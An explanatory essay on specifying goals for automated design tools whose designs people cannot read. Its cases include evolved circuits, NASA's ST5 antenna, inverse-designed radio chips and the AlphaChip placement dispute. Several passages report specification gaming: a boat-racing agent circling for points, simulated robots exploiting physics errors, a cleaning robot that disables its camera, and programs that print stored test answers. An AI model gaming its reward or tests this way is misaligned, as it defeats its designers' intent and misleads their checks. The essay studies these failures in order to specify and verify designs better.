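# Specifying Goals for Automated Design Tools Whose Outputs People Cannot Check by Reading

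## Stating the problem instead of designing the solution

The user of an automated design tool writes a specification, which states what a design must do, and the tool searches for a design that meets it. The design may be a circuit, a computer program, the layout of a scientific experiment or a trained machine-learning model. *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017), a survey of systems that write programs, traces the idea to work on constructive mathematics in 1932. The first automatic systems used a theorem prover to construct a proof of the specification, then extracted a program from the proof. Later researchers evolved programs by imitating natural selection, engineers in the 1990s evolved circuits in physical hardware, and the coding agents of 2026 write large codebases from instructions in English.

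*Evolved Structures* (McClelland, 2024) describes work at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in which the engineer defines the requirements and objectives for a spacecraft part, and commercial software generates a part that meets them. According to NASA, a specialist starts from the mission's requirements and draws the surfaces where the part will touch the instrument or spacecraft, along with any bolts and fittings. The software fills in the rest. The resulting parts weigh less and tolerate higher loads than parts that people design, and McClelland says they look "somewhat alien and weird". The subheading of Popular Science's *NASA is using AI to help design lighter parts* reads "The algorithms do need a human eye".

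A person can learn something about a metal part by looking at it, but much less about a neural network with a billion parameters or a program longer than anyone has time to read. An engineer who designs by hand can normally explain why each piece is there, because they had a reason for it before they added it. An automated search keeps whatever scores well, whether or not a person can make sense of it. People who use these tools therefore often have to decide whether to trust a design without reading it and understanding how it works.

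### The loop of specification, search and evaluation

Gulwani and colleagues characterise a program synthesiser by the kind of constraints users can give it to express what they want, the space of programs it searches, and its search technique. The same description fits tools that produce circuits or trained models. A person supplies the specification and the space of allowed designs. The tool generates a candidate and passes it to an evaluator, which scores or accepts it. In most methods, the result guides the choice of the next candidate. The cycle repeats until a candidate passes or the budget runs out, and the tool returns the best design it found. If D is the set of allowed designs and s(d) is the score of a design d, the tool looks for the d in D with the largest s(d). The person's intent, including anything they didn't write down, affects the outcome only through D, s and whatever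 preferences the toolmaker built into the search.

People restrict D because no tool can try everything. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Gulwani and colleagues report that a leading tool of their day for shortening code could explore a space of 10⁷⁹ programs, whereas discovering an expert implementation of MD5, a standard hash function, would require a space of 10⁵⁹⁴³. One remedy is to let the programmer write most of the program and leave holes for the tool to fill. Any such restriction is itself a design decision, and it is easy to forget. For example, Nilles, Shell and O'Kane (2018) point out in *Robot Design* that an algorithm for optimising the number and placement of a robot's legs will never try wheels.

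The evaluator, which may be a simulator, a test suite, a proof checker or a physical measurement, has to run very many times without a person present. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes that a neural network can practise a task only if the system can start a new attempt, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. When a simulator takes hours per run, engineers often train a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of the slow simulator or measurement, and use it to score most candidates. The surrogate introduces its own errors into the search.

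O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* summarizes Karpathy's view that older software automates what people can specify, while trained models automate what people can verify. This distinction is useful but can mislead, because whoever writes a verifier must specify what it checks, perhaps without noticing.

### What each form of specification leaves open

*GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025), which compares evolved programs with programs from language models, observes that expressing intent is often the hardest part of the task. In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) help explain why by distinguishing two functions of a specification, which are to describe what the task should accomplish and to give someone a way to check a solution. The equation x³ − x = 0 does both, since anyone can substitute an answer back in. "What is the longest river in the world?"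 is a clear request, but a person who has to ask it cannot recognise a wrong answer.

A logical formula relating inputs to outputs is the most exact form of specification because it leaves no doubt about what it requires. However, Gulwani and colleagues note that a complete formula often looks as complicated to the user as the program itself, so people who write specifications settle for partial ones. Stoica and colleagues give the example of a condition that requires a to be greater than b but does not specify the exact relation between them, so many wrong outputs satisfy it.

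Examples require much less of the user. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, infers a text transformation from a few sample rows. Given the single example "John Smith" → "Smith, J.", its search space may contain millions of programs that fit, according to Gulwani and colleagues, and most of them do not do what the user had in mind. For example, a program that printed "Smith, J." for every name would fit. Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, call such problems "radically ill-posed". Synthesisers usually handle this by favouring some programs over others, such as simpler ones. Pu and colleagues added a preference for programs that a rational user would have chosen those examples to convey. In their user study, on a simple grid-layout task, participants communicated more effectively with this synthesiser than with one that lacked the preference,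 though it still had to guess which program they wanted.

Tests are like examples, except that a test can check one property of an output without specifying the whole output. They do not cover inputs that nobody tried or properties that nobody checked. Code can pass all its functional tests and still let an attacker inject commands into a database, a flaw that Stoica and colleagues list among the known failures of code written by language models. They add that most everyday software gets by with such weak specifications because a crash does little harm and a restart fixes it. The same reasoning does not justify weak specifications for reactor control.

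A score replaces pass or fail with a number such as weight, speed or error rate. This suits a search because the tool can distinguish a poor design from a slightly better one. But a score ranks designs only on what it measures, which is often a stand-in for what the developer wants. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of image recognition, where the developer wants a model that classifies any image correctly but in practice asks for the fewest mistakes on one particular set of images.

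Plain language is the easiest form to write a specification in, but the hardest to make precise. Stoica and colleagues give the example of asking how long it takes to go from Venice to Paris, which could mean a flight in Europe or a drive from California to Texas. People handle such requests by asking questions and drawing on what they know about each other. A tool can imitate some of this. For example, Stoica and colleagues propose generating many programs from the same prompt, finding inputs for which their outputs differ, and showing the differences to the user, who may then see what the prompt left out.

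Sometimes the best specification is another program. A slow but trustworthy program defines the correct output for every input, so the tool only has to find a faster equivalent. Any bug in the slow program then becomes part of the requirement.

None of these forms captures unstated constraints, the requirements that experts take for granted and would mention only if asked. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room. If its goal covers only the box, the robot will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a room holds many things that should not be broken, and listing them all may not be feasible. In their survey of program synthesis, Gulwani and colleagues write that people who commission software often do not imagine the full scope of what they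 want until they begin working with a programmer or a tool. Nilles and colleagues think robot designers are very unlikely to write a perfect specification at the first attempt. Their evidence is the experience of researchers at two workshops, not a controlled study, but it agrees with what Gulwani and colleagues report about software.

### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

Omissions from a specification do more damage as the search gets stronger. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Rudner and Toner give the example of managers who want employees to understand a topic and so require them to attend a yearly training session, which the employees mostly ignore. Attendance may have been a fair sign of interest while it was voluntary, but it stopped being one when it became compulsory. Specification gaming is the corresponding failure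 in machines, where a system satisfies the specification as written but defeats its intent. In a well-known case that Rudner and Toner also describe, a program learning to play a boat-racing game never finished the race because it earned more points by circling endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly catching fire. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because the search favours whatever scores higher.

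### Wrong specifications and failures to meet correct ones

A design tool can produce a bad result even from a good specification. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the process went wrong. If the designer wrote the wrong objective, the system causes harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. If the objective was right, harm can still come from poor training data or from a model too limited to represent what it should learn. In an intermediate case, the designer has a correct way of judging results but it takes too many resources to use often, and the system extrapolates badly from the few judgements it gets. For example, an office-cleaning robot that switches off its camera because it is rewarded for seeing no mess has a bad specification, but the specification may be fine if the robot learned to mop in an office and then behaves dangerously on a factory floor.

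The difference decides the remedy. More computing time, a better search method or more data can help a tool that falls short of a correct specification. Given a wrong one, the same improvements make matters worse, because the tool becomes better at finding whatever the writer failed to exclude. Amazon's experimental tool for screening job applicants illustrates the trap. As Rudner and Toner tell it, the developers trained the model on the résumés of people whom Amazon had hired before, and it gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It did what its training asked, which was to favour applicants who resembled past hires. More accurate learning would have reproduced the old pattern more faithfully. (Rudner and Toner say it is unclear how far Amazon used the tool.)

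If a returned design doesn't meet the specification as written, the tool is at fault, but if it does and people are still unhappy with it, the specification is at fault. This distinction is less clear with tests. A program might pass a hundred tests and then fail on the next input. If those tests were the whole specification, the program met it, but the specification was incomplete. If they were a sample from a fuller written requirement, the program violated that requirement and the tests missed it.

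### What a reader gains, and what can replace reading

Reading a design can alert a person to a requirement that nobody wrote down. Stoica and colleagues asked for a Java program that counts the word "The" in a file and got one that ignored capitalisation. Someone who reads the code can see this, realise that the request was unclear, and correct it. Tests and proofs are weak substitutes for reading because both start from requirements people have already thought of. Physical trials are better substitutes because a robot on real ground is subject to friction and gravity whether or not the specification mentions them. Nilles and colleagues report that prototypes often reveal constraints that were not apparent at the start. But a trial can expose only the constraints that matter under its own conditions, and someone still has to notice the result.

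A reader who understands a mechanism can also predict what it will do in cases outside the tests. A proof can replace that prediction for a specific property, and it is more reliable than reading because it covers every input, while a tired reader may miss some. But it doesn't cover other properties, and if the design is a physical object, the proof applies only to a mathematical model of it. Tests allow only statistical predictions, which the arithmetic below quantifies.

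Designs that people cannot read are also hard to repair. Stoica and colleagues describe how a programmer narrows a fault from the whole system to a component, then to a function, then to a few instructions. This depends on the design having parts with separate jobs. They note that finding the root of a problem in a large language model is far from trivial, even for someone with access to every parameter. A failed test or measurement identifies a case in which the design goes wrong, but doesn't locate the cause. The user can add that case to the specification and search again, but the new design may differ from the old one everywhere, so evidence about the old design is of little use in judging the new one.

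Finally, a reader may see that a design has exploited its evaluator. For example, a program that recognises the test inputs and prints stored answers would get a perfect score, but the trick is obvious to someone reading the code. When people cannot read the design, they can use a held-out test, which the tool cannot see or optimise against while it searches. Physical measurement serves the same purpose for designs that come out of a simulator. Rudner and Toner mention simulated robots that climbed walls by wiggling, exploiting errors in the simulated physics. They consider such crude exploits easy to catch before deployment and worry more about subtle ones that appear only at large scale or after a long time. A proof rules out stored answers because it has to hold for all inputs, but a design can still exploit a loophole in the formula being proved.

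### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose a tool returns a program that nobody can read, and the user runs it on 3,000 random inputs without a failure. If the inputs are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The upper limit on p, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the limit for n trials with no events as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 3,000 tests, this is 0.0998 per cent. Statisticians often approximate the limit as 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A service that handles a million requests a day could fail about a thousand times a day and still be within this limit.

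Stricter targets quickly require many more runs. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) calculate that establishing a bound of one failure in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure.

The bound holds only if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in real use, which software engineers call the operational profile. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) places this condition on any reliability claim based on random testing. Ray and Thakkar describe a safety monitor whose fault can occur only on inputs of 50 or more. Under the usage they assume, about one input in 176 is that large, so about 17 of 3,000 random tests would use inputs in that range. Even if all 17 pass, the failure rate in that range could be 16 per cent. If conditions change and large inputs become common, the figure of 0.1 per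 cent no longer applies, although the program is the same.

Selecting among candidates also invalidates the bound. A program with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If twenty such programs each get a fresh set of 3,000 tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. A tool that generates thousands of candidates and keeps those that pass will therefore keep some that passed by chance. The bound holds only if the search never uses the 3,000 tests and the user applies them once, to the final design.

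Proof can reduce the amount of testing. Ray and Thakkar divide the inputs into regions, use an automatic solver to settle the regions it can handle, and sample only from the rest. If the solver shows that failures can occur only in a region containing one input in a thousand, the three billion runs fall to three million. The method works only on programs that a solver can analyze. Of the 601 programs in a public test collection, 158 used features their tool could not handle, such as pointers and floating-point numbers, and another 147 exceeded the time limit. Further exclusions left 126. The tool determined the failure rate exactly for 59 of these, but Ray and Thakkar had to assume an input distribution because the collection did not supply one.

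## Circuits evolved in physical hardware

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, had a computer search for an electronic circuit by testing each candidate on a real chip rather than in a simulator. He set no rules about what a circuit should look like. The search produced a working circuit that Thompson was never able to explain completely.

His search method was an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate designs, each written as a string of data that serves as its genes. A fitness function scores each candidate. Selection gives higher-scoring candidates more offspring, and mutation makes small random changes to the copies. Many versions also use crossover, which joins part of one parent's string to part of another's. The offspring form the next generation, and the cycle repeats. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising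 Creativity of Digital Evolution*, compare this to a horse breeder pairing the fastest animals. The same procedure can evolve computer programs.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip containing a grid of small logic cells. Bits in the chip's memory determine what each cell computes and which neighbours it connects to, so writing new bits creates a new circuit. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes using a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, which took 1,800 bits to configure and so had about 10⁵⁴² possible configurations. None of them could damage the chip, so the algorithm could try any of them.

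The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the input, but Thompson supplied neither. Each cell passes on a signal in less than five nanoseconds, which is far shorter than the waves' periods of 1 millisecond and 0.1 milliseconds. Thompson says many people thought the task was impossible.

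He started with 50 random strings. For each one, the computer reset the chip, wrote the bits and played ten half-second tones in random order, five at each frequency. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage during each tone. If R₁ is the total for the 1 kHz tones and R₁₀ the total for the 10 kHz tones, the fitness was proportional to

|k₁R₁ − k₂R₁₀|

where k₁ and k₂ are two nearly equal constants. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 places went to offspring, and the best string could expect twice as many of these as the median string. Crossover had a probability of 0.7, and mutation changed an average of 2.7 bits per string. Each evaluation took about five seconds, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

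Thompson had to close a loophole in this score. With both constants set to 1, circuits that just copied the input to the output earned a little credit, because the integrator gave slightly different readings for the two frequencies. The search got stuck on these circuits until he chose constants that gave them a score of zero. An earlier evaluator, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, failed because it gave no credit for small improvements.

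The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 2,550, the best circuit's output had waveforms that Thompson says would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and he took his final circuit from generation 5,000. Digital designers follow rules that keep each gate fully on or fully off whenever its output matters. Thompson's score did not enforce those rules, so the search could also use the voltages in between.

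To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced the wiring and discarded every cell with no path to the output, which left about half of them. He then had a program hold cells at constant values and keep each change that did not lower the score. This reduced the working circuit to 32 cells, including some he had discarded when he traced the wiring. Holding one of those at a constant value badly degraded the circuit, even though the cell's computed output did not reach the circuit's output. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

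The circuit also depended on temperature. During evolution the chip's case stayed within five degrees of 31.2 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly in that range. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43.0 °C and cooled it to 23.5 °C, and at each temperature the output was unsteady for one of the two tones. When he loaded the same bits into another region of the chip, the score fell by about 7 per cent, although another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect there. A further 100 generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

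The circuits needed to tolerate temperature changes and differences between chips, but this constraint was unstated. Thompson proposed adding it to the evaluator by testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He warned that this might fail because no set of tests could cover every combination.

### What later analysis could explain

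Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later tried to work out how the circuit told the tones apart. They found that its output changed only when the input fell from high to low, and settled within 200 nanoseconds of the fall. While the input was high, the circuit seemed to be doing nothing, because most of it reached a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds and stayed there. Yet the output after the fall depended on how long the input had been high.

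They monitored the power consumption, routed internal signals to an external pin, and built an on-chip detector for very short pulses, but found no hidden activity. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy of the circuit built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. Their best guess was that an unknown stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged while the input was high, but they could not confirm it.

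When the input fell, one part of the circuit began to oscillate in a way that depended on the length of the pulse, and the other parts turned this difference in oscillation into a steady output. The timing of the signals between the parts was critical. The seemingly disconnected cells lay on or beside the paths of these signals. Changing the delays along those paths in simulation caused faults similar to those caused by disturbing the cells.

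This partial understanding helped Thompson and Layzell assess whether the circuit would keep working. A circuit with feedback loops can behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change. Five-second tests that each begin with a reset would not reveal this, however many times someone repeated them. Even without knowing how the timing worked, Thompson and Layzell judged such a change highly unlikely, because they knew that every high half-cycle of the input returned the circuit's logic to the same fixed state.

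### The oscillator that picked up radio signals

Layzell also built a board on which a computer could connect transistors through programmable switches. In 2002, Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described using it to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular repeating signal. The target was 25 kHz, using ten transistors and no capacitors. Their fitness function was:

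- If f > 60 Hz, fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)
- If f ≤ 60 Hz, fitness = a

Here a is the amplitude of the output, f is its average frequency, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured. The three parts of the score rewarded a strong signal, a steady frequency and a frequency close to the target. The constant k converted frequency to volts, with the 25 kHz target equal to 3 volts, so a perfectly steady signal at the target added 3 to the score. The evaluator took 20 samples at intervals of 100 microseconds, covering 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency.

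Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but when Bird and Layzell examined them with an oscilloscope, they saw weak signals of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits seemed to be amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. Metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

The amplitude term, a, made this possible. It appears in both lines of the fitness function and is the entire score in the second, so a circuit that amplified noise ranked above one with no output. Layzell included the term because ten randomly connected transistors are extremely unlikely to oscillate, and in preliminary experiments that rewarded only oscillation, the search had nothing to build on. Rewarding any output gave the search a starting point, but it also favoured amplifiers. An amplifier that picked up a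 radio signal steady for 2 milliseconds could earn the frequency reward as well. No term required the circuit to generate the signal itself, as an oscillator does.

Bird and Layzell had anticipated one outside signal, the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity. They used the 60 Hz cutoff to exclude it, but the cutoff did not block radio signals. A longer sampling window might have exposed the fluctuations during the search, but a steady transmission could still have passed.

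The oscilloscope revealed the problem because it showed the signal, while the search used only a score from a brief sample. However, a measuring instrument can become part of a design. In Layzell's earlier experiments, some circuits used the attached oscilloscope as a path to ground and stopped working when he unplugged it.

Even the successful oscillators depended on their surroundings. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In a typical oscillator, swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Bird and Layzell could not establish exactly how these circuits worked either, and simulated versions did not oscillate.

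Lehman and colleagues sort 32 anecdotes from researchers into four categories, one of which is misspecified fitness functions. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) add 26 anecdotes from other areas of machine learning and argue that today's large models can make such failures worse. Both collections consist of surprising cases, so they cannot show how often such failures occur.

### NASA's ST5 antenna

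On 22 March 2006, NASA launched three small satellites for its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, which carried an antenna that an evolutionary algorithm had designed. Engineers evaluated candidate designs in a simulator and then measured the finished antenna.

Linden, Hornby and colleagues report that the antenna originally had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm across. Its gain had to be at least 0 dBic at angles of 40 to 80 degrees from its axis, all the way round. This means that in those directions it had to radiate at least as strongly as an ideal antenna that radiates equally in every direction. The requirements also limited how much power it could reflect back into the electronics at its two operating frequencies.

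Each candidate was a short set of construction steps, such as adding a wire of a certain length or turning by a certain angle. Jason Lohn, one of the engineers, said in a NASA statement carried by SpaceNews that the team specified how the antenna should perform and the program kept the designs that came closest. The initial design took about ten hours of computing.

According to Tech Briefs, the team built the best antenna from each of two evolutionary algorithms. NASA changed the mission's orbit while these were in flight-qualification testing, so the antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic between 0 and 40 degrees. The first design had four identical arms, and the engineers knew this symmetry would leave a gap in the signal along the axis, so they restricted the new search to a single arm. They also ruled out branches, which had been hard to manufacture precisely. Because the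 satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, they added a term for even coverage to the score.

The new score left a margin for error. Its target gain between 40 and 80 degrees was 2 dBic, although the requirement was 0. It stopped rewarding reductions in reflected power once a design was comfortably within the limits, so sacrificing coverage for further reductions would not improve the score.

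Within a month the team had a new prototype, a bent wire with an organic-looking shape that an expert would be unlikely to design. Engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center measured it in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves, and confirmed that it met the requirements. The team then used a mock-up of the satellite to compare evolved antennas with a contractor's conventional design. Two conventional antennas achieved 38 per cent efficiency, one conventional and one evolved antenna together achieved 80 per cent, and two evolved antennas achieved 93 per cent.

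### Why NASA could trust the antenna

NASA could measure its finished antenna against a list of requirements without knowing why the wire bent where it did. It therefore did not have to trust the entire design process, which Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) says engineers who evolve designs must do.

The list was also unusually complete. Antenna engineers already knew which quantities determine whether a spacecraft can communicate and could measure all of them from outside. A plain wire has no feedback loops or stored state, so its behaviour is unlikely to change suddenly after a month. Its gain also varies smoothly with direction, so engineers can estimate it well between closely spaced measurements. Thompson's circuit had feedback loops and an unknown timing mechanism, and good results on one chip were little evidence of how it would perform on the next.

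The antenna was easier to copy, too. Its shape and material largely determine how it radiates, and a manufacturer can reproduce both within known tolerances. Thompson's circuit depended on small electrical differences between chips, which its 1,800 bits did not specify. The evolved radio needed computers in the room. The antenna's search could not exploit such accidents because the simulator did not include them. It could have exploited errors in the simulator, but the chamber measurements would have revealed any that affected the required performance.

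Flight qualification covered other risks. Such programmes typically test hardware under vibration and extreme temperatures, whether or not the search included those conditions. Thompson's tests with the light bulb and the open window served a similar purpose, and they showed where his circuit stopped working. He was investigating what unconstrained evolution could do, so the comparison does not prove that evolution on physical chips can never produce a reliable circuit. His plan to use ten chips might have produced a reliable one.

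NASA's engineers knew enough about antennas to reject the four-arm design when the orbit changed. But they could not give a reason for each bend, so they could not work out how to adjust individual bends. Instead, they ran a new search and measured the result from scratch.

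## Chip layouts generated from target behaviour

In inverse design, an engineer states how a structure should behave and a program searches for one that does. A search like this produced the ST5 antenna. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University uses inverse design for radio-frequency chips, which send and receive signals in phones, car radar and satellite links. The group uses a surrogate model to score candidates. Google trained a program to arrange the parts of much larger digital chips. Engineers cannot judge either tool's layouts by eye. The Princeton group could make and measure its components, but researchers still disagree about Google's layouts five years after Google published its method.

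Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) quotes Sengupta calling wireless chips "fundamentally handcrafted". According to the abstract of *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, engineers usually choose a known arrangement of standard elements, then adjust it by slowly sweeping its parameters or drawing on experience. Starting from such a template keeps the design understandable, because the engineer knows what each element is for, but it rules out every shape the template cannot describe. Sengupta's group drops the template and uses a search that can produce almost any pattern.

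### Scattering parameters as a specification

A radio-frequency structure has ports, where signals enter and leave. Suppose an engineer sends a wave of one frequency into port 1 of a filter with two ports. Part of the wave reflects back out of port 1, part emerges from port 2, and the rest turns into heat or radiates away. Scattering parameters record these proportions. S₁₁ is the reflected wave divided by the incoming wave, and S₂₁ is the wave leaving port 2 divided by the wave that entered port 1. Both are complex numbers, because the structure can shift a wave's timing as well as its size. The square of each parameter's magnitude gives a fraction of the power, so a structure with no energy source of its own must satisfy

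|S₁₁|² + |S₂₁|² ≤ 1

at every frequency. An engineer might ask for a filter with |S₂₁|² above 0.8 at 30 GHz and below 0.01 at 40 GHz. This is an exact specification, and it says nothing about shape.

A target behaviour can still omit something important. An antenna should reflect little of the power fed to it, so engineers want a small S₁₁, which measures reflection. However, a dummy load, a resistor that turns the power into heat, also reflects almost nothing. A reader made this point in the comments on Hackaday's *Bruteforcing Accidental Antenna Designs* (2026), an article about a hobbyist who searched for antenna shapes with a simulator. The hobbyist's score did include a penalty for low radiation efficiency, and the results were checked in a second simulator. The few antennas that the hobbyist built performed roughly as predicted, but that performance was unimpressive.

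### How the Princeton search works

Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published their method in Nature Communications in December 2024. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* explains that they represented each structure as a grid of pixels, each with two possible states. The structures ranged from 200 micrometres square, with 10 × 10 pixels, to 500 micrometres square, with 25 × 25. The smallest size therefore has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible layouts, and the largest has about 10¹⁸⁸.

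The team used electromagnetic software to produce a training set of layouts and their properties. For each size, they trained a separate convolutional neural network, a type common in image recognition, to predict a layout's scattering parameters and radiation directly from its pixels. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for layouts, using the network's predictions to score them. It started with 4,000 random layouts, held a tournament to select those whose predicted properties were closest to the target, and changed them at random to produce the next pool of 4,000.

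Designing a structure 300 micrometres square took about six minutes, roughly 5,000 times faster than the 21 days required by traditional methods. That time almost certainly does not include producing the training set, but engineers can reuse a trained network for any number of target behaviours in structures of the same size.

Picking the best of 4,000 predictions favours layouts whose performance the network overestimates, just as testing many programs lets some pass by luck. The network may therefore be accurate on typical layouts but wrong about the one selected. *Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits*, another paper on the same approach, states in its abstract that accurate predictors can be hard to train for free-form layouts, but that the right way of modelling the layouts can overcome this.

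The team checked for such errors by fabricating a handful of designs, which performed much as the networks had predicted. Their method had generated antennas, filters, power splitters and resonators, but *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* does not report which of these the team made or how far the measurements differed from the predictions. The measurements support the designs the team built, but they cover too few designs to estimate how often errors in the surrogate lead the search to a poor design.

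Uday Khankhoje, one of the researchers, said the devices "ran counter to the usual rules of thumb and human intuition". Sengupta said of the layouts, "Humans cannot really understand them." People still choose the target response, the size of the structure and the training data, then build and measure the result. According to Princeton University, Sengupta hopes to automate the laborious parts of the work so that designers can discover new architectures and functions.

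### Later radio and photonic designs

The early searches produced a metal structure for a circuit that people had already planned. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025) adds a program that chooses the circuit's topology, meaning which components it has and how they connect. In reinforcement learning, a program makes many attempts and learns from the reward each one receives.

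Sengupta described the newer tools in IEEE Spectrum, whose July 2026 issue covered radio-chip design (IEEE, 2026). Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* quotes his remark that one amplifier looked like "an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code". His group now uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a finished design in small steps. The model takes about six minutes to produce a structure ready for fabrication. Boing Boing reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Electronics For You reports more cautiously that the fabricated circuits matched expert designs and outperformed them in some cases.

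According to USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026), the Princeton research used a single layer of metal, although a modern chip can have up to two dozen. Newer algorithms at the University of Southern California use several, and the university credits the extra layers for much of its chips' smaller size and higher performance. Each added layer also multiplies the number of possible layouts.

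Inverse design works for light as well as radio waves. Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* describes three components for photonic chips, which carry signals as light: a wavelength splitter, a device that sorts light by its spatial pattern, and a mirror. The researchers told the program what each component should do to the light and how sharply its edges could curve. They limited the curvature because factories cannot make arbitrarily fine shapes, however well those shapes perform in simulation. The mirrors, about 11 micrometres long, reflected up to 98.5 per cent of the light. When the researchers placed mirrors in pairs, light bounced between them more than 100 times, which showed that the material absorbed little of it.

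### Google's floorplanner

A digital chip contains hundreds of thousands or millions of standard cells, which are small logic gates, and a smaller number of macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories. Where the macros go affects the chip's wire length, speed and power consumption. In June 2021, Google researchers reported in Nature that a program trained by reinforcement learning could place the macros in under six hours. They claimed its layouts were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Google later named the system AlphaChip.

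Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, explain how it works. The program divides the chip into a grid, groups the standard cells into clusters and places the macros one at a time. A second algorithm then positions the clusters, treating the connections between components as forces. The program receives its reward only after this step, and the reward is the negative of a proxy cost:

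proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Wirelength estimates how much wire the layout needs, density measures how crowded the components are, and congestion estimates how crowded the wires will be. The weights are the ones Cheng and colleagues used, on advice from Google engineers. The program can use the proxy cost to score each attempt without routing every wire and analysing the finished layout. The proxy cost has no term for whether signals arrive on time, although timing was one of the measures the Nature paper used to compare layouts.

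Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that AlphaChip once arranged components in a doughnut shape, which surprised the engineers but later proved to work better. The account comes from Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who helped develop AlphaChip.

### Failed replications and Google's replies

The first challenge came from a 2022 study inside Google, which claimed that simulated annealing, a much older method, outperformed the new one. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements, and accepts some harmful changes early on to avoid getting stuck. According to Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, a Google committee declined to publish the study because its experiments did not support its conclusions. Cheng and colleagues then tested the method outside Google, and their 2023 conference paper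 also found that annealing usually did better.

Goldie and colleagues replied that the outside team had not run their method. AlphaChip learns from practice blocks before it attempts a new one, and Cheng and colleagues skipped this pre-training. In Google's own experiment, a program without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six. Goldie and colleagues also complained that the test used 26 processes instead of 512 to gather experience, stopped training too early, and used chips with 45- and 12-nanometre technology, although Google designs at 7 nanometres and below.

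Cheng and colleagues repeated the work with these objections in mind, and their revised paper describes where things stood in November 2025. They started from weights that Google had pre-trained and released in August 2024, used 256 processes, doubled the suggested amount of training and added 7-nanometre designs. On the one 7-nanometre design that Google had published, they got a proxy cost of 0.761, better than Google's reference result of 0.787. This is good evidence that they were now running the program properly.

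Pre-training shortened the routed wire by about 31 per cent on the 45-nanometre version of BlackParrot, a processor with 220 macros, so AlphaChip could probably have done better than it did in the 2023 test. But annealing still had the lower proxy cost in six of nine comparisons and the shorter wire in seven, though AlphaChip had better overall timing in most of them. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measures in five of six cases. According to Cheng and colleagues, placing BlackParrot's macros took about 21,500 processor-hours with AlphaChip, 900 with annealing and fewer than three with a commercial tool.

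The new tests also removed one of the original criticisms. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues had found that AlphaChip's wires were up to 10 per cent shorter when it received starting positions from a commercial tool, which suggested that the tool accounted for some of AlphaChip's performance. Goldie and colleagues tested AlphaChip without the starting positions and saw no loss. When Cheng and colleagues repeated their experiment on a different design, the starting positions made little difference.

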